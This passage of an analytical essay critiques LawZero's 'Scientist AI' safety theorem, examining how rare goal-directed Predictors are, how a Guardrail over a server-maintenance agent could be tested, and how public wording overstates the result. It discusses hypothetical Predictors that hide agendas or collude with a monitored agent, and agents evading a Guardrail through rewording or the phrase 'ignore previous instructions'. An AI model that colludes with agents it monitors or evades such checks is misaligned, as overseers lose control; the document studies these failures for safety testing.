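The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 in a million. The theorem uses the worst band, so its limit is looser, at 10 × 5 = 50 in a million, but holds whichever band training ends up in.

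The proof is only arithmetic, so its safety conclusion depends on the assumption about C_bad. Formally, Bengio and colleagues require only that C_bad is finite, which is not enough to ensure safety. If one random Predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training always found a dangerous one, C_bad would be a trillion and the bound would be 1. The product of C_bad and the probability that a random Predictor is dangerous has to be small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's public claim that the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small" therefore relies on arguments about these factors, not on measurements.

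The argument for a small C_bad is that training rewards accuracy and consistency, and the loss does not depend directly on whether a Predictor would cause H. Training could therefore favour dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some other feature that it rewards.

For readers who reject this, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that doesn't involve C_bad. If enough computing power brings the Predictor to the posterior, and the posterior stays within A_safe behind the Guardrail, the system is safe in the limit. But developers always have to stop training before the limit, so this doesn't establish that the network they sell is safe. Both results depend on the posterior being safe. If it exceeded A_safe, Predictors very close to it would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell could be close to 1.

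Lowering A_safe doesn't always give a better guarantee. For the harm with a background probability of 0.001, suppose training produces a dangerous Predictor at most 50 times in a million. With A_safe = 1, the overall probability of H is below 0.0028, even if dangerous Predictors always cause it. With A_safe = 0.1, an acceptable Predictor can raise the probability only to 0.0011, but more Predictors count as dangerous. If this raises the chance of training one to 1%, the limit on the overall probability rises to about 0.011. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and leave the choice of A_safe to the designer.

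### Intention as improbable success

The case for a small R_shell is based on the idea that a system shows intention when it reliably reaches outcomes that unaimed behaviour almost never reaches. If a stranger opens a safe with a six-digit code on her first attempt, she may have been lucky, although the chance was one in a million. If she does the same with two more safes, we can infer that she almost certainly knew the codes, even if we know nothing about her thoughts.

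Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to harms that require many coordinated errors. They compare finding a Predictor that makes all of these errors to finding a needle in a haystack, which requires some signal that the search is getting closer. Reinforcement learning on outcomes could provide that signal, but their training method excludes it. So they expect dangerous Predictors to arise only rarely by chance, and they see no reason for training to favor them.

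We can infer a goal from a pattern of errors only if we know what errors look like without one. A thermometer stuck at 15 °C in a 20 °C room will read too low 10,000 times in a row. Independent random errors would almost never all fall in the same direction, so the pattern is good evidence of a common cause, but that cause may be a fault, as it is here, rather than a goal.

### One flaw behind ten thousand errors

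This weakens the most striking figure in the formal paper, the 10^−20000 from the mental-health example, because that figure treats 10,000 errors as independent. The table shows how the share of dangerous Predictors depends on the number of errors the harm requires, assuming that 1% of Predictors make any given error and one in a million has a single flaw that produces them all.

| Errors required | Share if all errors are independent | Share if one in a million also has the flaw |
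|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−2 | about 10^−2 |
| 3 | 10^−6 | about 2 × 10^−6 |
| 4 | 10^−8 | about 10^−6 |
| 10,000 | 10^−20000 | about 10^−6 |

Harm that requires more than four errors is hardly any rarer than harm that requires four. A Predictor that has made four errors is about 100 times more likely to have the flaw than to have been unlucky, so it will almost certainly make a fifth.

The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, because R_shell is the actual share of dangerous Predictors, whatever causes their errors. But if the errors aren't independent, 10^−20000 is no evidence that R_shell is small. The appendix by Bengio and colleagues uses a better quantity, the effective number of independent errors that the harm requires. If the harm required twenty independent flaws, each found in 1% of Predictors, the share would be 10^−40. If one flaw is enough, the share equals the fraction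 of Predictors that have it.

A single weight can be such a flaw. The last layer of many networks adds the same number to the log-odds of every answer. If that number is 0.04 too high, every forecast that should be 0.5 becomes 0.51, which is the bias that moved the walk by 200. This raises the average loss by only 0.0002 nats per question. Training would probably correct this error, since every question contributes to the correction, but it would correct an offset that affected only questions about slow psychological harm much more weakly.

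LawZero requires training to include questions about harm. This helps, but how much depends on the weight those questions get. Suppose they make up 1% of training, and a Predictor's average logarithmic loss is 0.01 nats above the minimum. If all of the excess loss comes from the questions about harm, it averages 1 nat per harm question. With that much excess loss, the Predictor could give a harm a probability of 3.5% when the correct probability is 50%.

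Bengio and colleagues also give a geometric argument that such a concentration of error is rare. They treat a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each question. In the simplest case, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. If 1% of the dimensions concern the harm, they contain 1% of the arrow's squared length on average. Suppose a Predictor is dangerous when those dimensions contain at least 2%. The chance that it is dangerous is below 10^−849 with a million dimensions, but with 1,000 dimensions the same formula only guarantees that the chance is below 0.14.

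They expect dangerous Predictors to be so rare because the number of possible questions is enormous. However, they acknowledge that this advantage can collapse if errors about harm lie along "flat" directions, in which a Predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. A shared offset on rarely asked questions is an example. The argument therefore depends more on how independently a real network can get questions wrong than on how many questions there are.

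### Harms that need only one error

Some harms don't require coordination. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero imagines a user asking whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The Guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

One wrong estimate would be enough to release the answer, but the error would have to be large. If the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and α is 0.5, the Guardrail would have to estimate the risk at below about 0.17% instead of 30%. Bengio and colleagues' argument includes harms that require very large errors, and an error of this size on a given question may well be rare.

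But there are many dangerous questions. If a Predictor has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of making such an error on each of 10,000 questions, it has a 63% chance of making at least one. Adding questions makes a harm less likely if it requires an error on every question, but more likely if one error is enough. For harms that need only one error, R_shell could be so large that the bound would be useless. Since LawZero's case leaves out one-off honest mistakes, a developer worried about toxins needs some other protection against them.

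### Rare before training and rare after it

Even if dangerous Predictors are extremely rare among random ones, training might still find them, because a random draw would almost never produce a well-trained network of any kind. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) introduces a method for estimating how likely a random draw is to land on a network that behaves like a given trained one. The estimated probability fell as training went on, and it was lower for "poisoned" networks, which generalised badly, than for unpoisoned networks that generalised well.

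The second result fits LawZero's expectation that bad networks are rare among random ones. But researchers still trained poisoned networks, so their rarity gave no protection once something in training favoured them. LawZero can reply that its method excludes signals like poisoning, but the developer still has to rule out accidental signals.

She also needs to know whether training is equally likely to produce any of the networks with the same loss. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested something close to this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using small image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to two values. They compared gradient training with random draws from all the networks that classified every training image correctly. Gradient training did better on new images, but its advantage generally shrank as they increased the number of training images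 from 30 to 600.

So training can strongly favour some networks over others that fit the data equally well, at least when data are scarce. In these experiments it favoured the better ones, and the shrinking gap is mildly encouraging for LawZero. But the experiments compared typical networks, whereas C_bad concerns a tiny minority. Training could raise the dangerous share from one in a billion to one in a thousand without visibly changing the average accuracy.

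Bengio and colleagues suggest a more direct check on C_bad. Researchers would take Predictors with similar losses, choose a group to stand in for the dangerous ones, and test whether any feature that the training program responds to, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss, predicts which Predictors are in the group. Suppose the group contains one in 10,000 Predictors overall but one in 50 of those with unusually low curvature. Training that favoured low curvature could then make the group up to 200 times more common. If none of the features predicted membership, that would support a small C_bad, but only for dangers that the stand-in group resembled.

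### Trying to refute the assumption

Bengio and colleagues also propose a test that could prove them wrong about R_shell. Researchers would sample many random initialisations and independent training runs, record their losses, and search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end. If they found many in one band, R_shell could not be small.

For example, suppose someone claims that at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous. If researchers draw 1,000 at random from a band and find three dangerous ones, the claim is almost certainly false, because the chance of finding that many if it were true is less than one in a billion. If they find none, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%. To support the claim with 95% confidence, they would need to draw about three million from each band and find no dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues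 accept that such tests can refute a small R_shell but can't establish it.

The draws also have to be fair. Bengio and colleagues mention adversarial search, but a search designed to find dangerous Predictors may find one even if they are extremely rare. Finding one shows that a dangerous Predictor exists in the band but gives very little evidence about how common they are.

It is hard to sample fairly from a low-loss band, because random networks almost never have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest methods from statistical physics, and Pakman and colleagues used one of these, the Wang–Landau algorithm. It changes a few weights at a time and is more likely to accept a change that leads to a kind of network it has seldom visited. It keeps adjusting these odds until it visits common and rare kinds about equally often, and the size of the adjustment gives an estimate of how rare each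 kind is. In principle, researchers could use it to count dangerous networks. But Pakman and colleagues had to evaluate the full training and test sets for every proposed change, and they needed several graphics processors even for their small classifiers. Testing a large Predictor's whole deployment at every step would take far more computation.

A developer may not need to know R_shell and C_bad separately. She could train 300 copies of her forecaster, starting from different random weights, and test each one. If none were dangerous, she could say with 95% confidence that her training method produces a dangerous forecaster less than about 1% of the time. This claim is much weaker than LawZero's, but it accounts for any effect training has on the share of forecasters that are dangerous.

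Whichever test she chooses, she has to be able to recognise a dangerous Predictor, and the definition of one depends on a posterior that nobody can calculate for the real world. She could calculate it for a simulated banking system whose rules she wrote herself. She would then learn how often her training method produces a dangerous Predictor in that simulation, but she would have to argue separately that real banks and depositors are similar enough to the simulated ones.

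## Writing the claim out and checking it

If the developer of the bank forecaster writes only that her network has no goals, nobody can tell which of the possible claims she is making. She can avoid this by filling in the blanks of one sentence:

> [System] has no goals in the sense that [meaning], under [conditions], with respect to [outcomes], to within [degree], and this supports [argument].

The last blank, the argument, is the easiest place to start. If she wants to argue that the network won't deceive readers, she has to show that its answers don't depend on how readers will react, and searching for stored objectives won't help much. If she starts from her test results instead, she may end up with a true sentence that supports no argument anyone needs. The argument also determines the outcomes, which are the harms she wants to rule out. She can fill in the degree once she knows how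 many people will rely on the network. The name of the system should identify one set of weights, because retraining produces a new network that she has to test again.

### The bank forecaster

Here is a weak version of her claim:

> The trained network has no goals regarding withdrawals from any of the 20 largest lenders, in the sense that its answers don't depend on whether depositors will read them. This holds to within an average of one percentage point per lender, on questions about banks' past accounts like those the newspaper asked in early 2026. It supports the argument that the network isn't misleading readers about those accounts in order to move deposits.

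To test this, she can ask each question twice, saying once that the newspaper will print the answer and once that it will go into an archive. Both prompts should say that a coin toss decided where the answer goes. Otherwise an honest network might infer that newspapers print more about troubled banks and adjust its answer. The claim is false if the two sets of answers differ by more than one point on average for any lender.

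She needs a lot of questions. Suppose the differences between paired answers have a standard deviation of five points. With 100 pairs per lender, each lender's average has a standard error of 0.5 points, so a completely unbiased network has about a 61% chance of seeming to fail for at least one of the 20 lenders. With 1,000 pairs per lender, the standard error falls to 0.16 points and false alarms almost disappear.

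This version doesn't cover forecasts of bank failures, which are what the newspaper wants to publish. For those she needs something stronger:

The trained network and the program that publishes its forecasts have no goals in the sense that neither favours a forecast for its effects on bank failures or the newspaper's sales. The claim covers every question the newspaper sends before the end of 2028, and it allows such a preference to shift each forecast by at most half a percentage point. The only exception is the program's published rule for choosing between self-consistent forecasts. The claim supports the argument that no hidden preference is steering bank failures.

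The exception covers cases where a calm forecast and an alarming one would both come true.

A single reproducible counterexample would refute the strong version of the claim. For example, a reviewer might find that any date after 2027 raises the forecasts for one lender's rivals by five points, with nothing in their accounts to explain it. No number of clean tests could establish the claim, so the person who trained the network also has to rely on how she trained it. Suppose the reviewer instead finds an email showing that a manager chose this version of the network because its published forecasts had the best record. The email would remove her main reason for believing the claim, but it wouldn't refute it, because the chosen version might still be unbiased.

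Even half a point may be too much when the honest forecast is just below the level at which depositors panic. She could lower the limit or have the program withhold forecasts so close to that level.

### A Guardrail over an AI agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers, and uses a Predictor to check each action before the agent carries it out. The harm to prevent is customer records leaving the company's network. A program blocks any action that the Predictor estimates would raise the log-odds of a leak by at least 0.5 compared with a default action. Bengio and colleagues note that a Guardrail over an agent needs a conservative default to fall back on. Doing nothing isn't always conservative, since stopping halfway through moving a database might leave the records exposed.

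The company could start with a weak claim:

> On actions like those the agent proposed in September, the Predictor has no goals with respect to leaks of customer records, in the sense that its estimates don't depend on whether the program will act on them. Any difference averages at most 0.05 in log-odds. This result supports the argument that the Predictor isn't deliberately letting this agent's actions through.

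The test again uses pairs of questions. In one question, the company tells the Predictor that its estimate will decide whether to block the action. In the other, it says that the estimate will only be logged. Both questions ask what would happen if the agent carried out the action, so an honest answer should be the same. If a typical estimate is 0.020 when it is only logged and 0.015 when it decides whether to block the action, the log-odds differ by 0.29 and the claim is false.

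A strong version would cover more actions:

> The Predictor has no goals with respect to leaks of customer records, in the sense that whether the program will act on its estimates changes them by no more than 0.1 in log-odds. This holds for every action the agent could propose in the next year, including actions designed to get past the Guardrail. It supports the argument that the Predictor won't take the agent's side.

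One action would be enough to refute this, if testers found that the Predictor reliably gave a lower estimate whenever the estimate counted.

However, neither version would help if the Predictor honestly failed to recognise a leak. According to TRT World, Bengio said that a guardrail AI should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and a claim about goals doesn't address how smart the guardrail is.

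The company therefore needs a second claim, about accuracy. Bengio and colleagues' definition of "epistemic caution" offers one way to write it. A Predictor fails at level ρ if it gives an event a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior gives it more than ρ, or makes the equivalent mistake near certainty. With ρ = 0.02, the Predictor fails if it puts the chance of a leak below 1% when the posterior puts it above 2%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions the Predictor will receive in use, assuming that training brings it close to the posterior on almost all of them.

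They add that the Predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual questions after any finite amount of training. An agent that keeps trying variants of a blocked action will tend to find those questions, so a failure rate measured on September's actions may be much too low.

The agent may also write text that the Predictor reads. Bengio and colleagues expect their design to resist some attacks through such text, because it would treat "ignore previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words and would not follow them. But their safety argument doesn't cover hostile queries. The company should at least test whether wording matters. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking that a Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, and the company could do this with the agent's descriptions of its own actions. If the estimate drops from 0.02 to 0.001 when the agent calls the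 same file transfer "routine maintenance", the company has reason to doubt the accuracy claim.

### LawZero's public wording

Much of LawZero's July 2026 press release is faithful to the formal paper. LawZero correctly explains that training never rewards the Predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers, and that separate code handles any actions. The last paragraph on the research gives readers a fair idea of the argument's scope. There, LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". It says the argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. LawZero also says it proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

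The headline, however, describes an AI with "no Hidden Agenda" on any subject. The theorem covers only a harm that the designers have named, so it doesn't show that unrelated agendas are unlikely. Defining the harm is also hard. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition good enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis, not the Predictor's training.

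LawZero also tells the public that causing serious harm would require coordinated, sustained dishonesty across many answers. In the paper, this is mostly a limit on which harms the argument covers, not a finding about serious harms in general.

Even the caveat about honest mistakes is narrower than the paper's. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Their exclusion would cover a thousand unrelated mistakes by a Predictor, but few readers would call that many "one-off".

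Some of the release's wording also extends the result from the Predictor to everything built around it. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor disinterested, but according to the release, the paper uses the word for the "Scientist AI system". In the same release, LawZero's Iulian Serban calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The paper does give the example of a Guardrail over a mental-health chatbot, but its argument leaves out hostile queries, so it can't show that the Predictor would withstand a frontier agent trying to get past it.

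LawZero's statement that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" also needs qualifying. Bengio and colleagues argue that the same training supports both, but their argument for accuracy requires further assumptions about data, language and computing power. The guarded system gets some of its safety by withholding answers, so a toxicologist with a legitimate question might get no answer even though the Predictor had an accurate one.

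LawZero (2026) added a subheading about an AI that "predicts the truth" to the newswire version of the release. The target for the paper's honest Predictor is the posterior, which can be wrong.

LawZero's other texts vary in how strongly they state the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own" as their aim, which is ambitious, but they allow that the estimator could end up with implicit preferences. *The Case for Scientist AI* concludes that LawZero's training "does not produce a schemer", although the theorem only limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor. The post acknowledges that some assumptions need empirical testing, and that a disinterested Predictor wouldn't be "a saint", because it could predict violations of a moral principle without caring about the principle.

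The same post, unusually, defines what it means by caring. In a footnote, LawZero says that a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. This causal definition is helpful but too broad. If someone asks the Predictor whether releasing a bank forecast would cause a run, an honest answer has to depend on what the release would do, so by this definition the Predictor would care about bank runs. A better definition would count only influence that isn't needed to make the answer accurate.

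It is also unclear which system LawZero will build. Bengio and colleagues specify that their Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, because it should learn only from data that attributes claims to their sources. However, TRT World reported that open-source AI models would train LawZero's system. If a product starts from an existing language model, it may have absorbed the human drives that the design is meant to exclude, and the formal argument won't cover it. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments with such a model could still provide evidence about the advantages of their method.

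People who retell the claim tend to drop the qualifications. Be Giant says the Scientist AI "has no goals of its own", in the present tense, although LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The summary line of Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a safety case that "backs" an AI built to block "the models you're already running". The podcast host Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, describes a predictor with "no goals at all", like a weather model that doesn't care about the weather. Weather forecasts don't change the weather, so the comparison leaves out the hardest cases, in which a forecast can affect the outcome, such as a prediction that a bank will fail.

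Using the sentence form, LawZero's theorem would support something like this:

> If a named harm requires many coordinated errors or very large ones, then under the stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that raises the log-odds of that harm under the posterior by more than a set amount when it answers ordinary queries behind its Guardrail.

This is too long for a headline, but "an AI design meant to make hidden agendas unlikely" would fit and would make clear that LawZero is describing a design and a probability.

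### Common faults

A reviewer can often spot a bad inference by comparing the sentence that gives the evidence with the sentence that draws the conclusion.

| Fault | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving one meaning and using another | The evidence and the conclusion concern different properties | Probes find no stored objective, so the forecasts can't be steering depositors |
| Moving from part to whole | "The Predictor" becomes "the system" | The Predictor is disinterested, so the Guardrail and its Scaffold are too |
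| Moving from tested inputs to all inputs | A sample becomes "never" or "any" | A million old questions reveal no bias, so the network never favours a lender |
| Leaving the excluded outcomes unnamed | Nobody can say which outcomes to test | The network has no hidden agenda |
| Treating a property of training as a property of the trained network | "Training doesn't reward this" becomes "the network doesn't do this" | Training never rewarded bank runs, so the network doesn't favour them |

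A writer can repair most of these by adding a premise or weakening the conclusion. To extend the claim from the Predictor to the whole system, the developer could add that the Scaffold publishes every forecast in the order the newspaper asks for them, which a reviewer can check in the code. To extend a claim about training to the trained network, she needs evidence about how far the network departs from the training objective, which is usually much harder to obtain.

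It also helps to ask the author, before any testing, what result would make her withdraw the claim. Suppose she writes only that her forecaster has no hidden agenda, and a reviewer later finds that it overestimates the risk at one lender's rivals by five points. She can reply that this is an error, not an agenda, and her claim is too vague to settle who is right. If she had written that the forecaster favours no lender by more than half a point, she would have to withdraw the claim.
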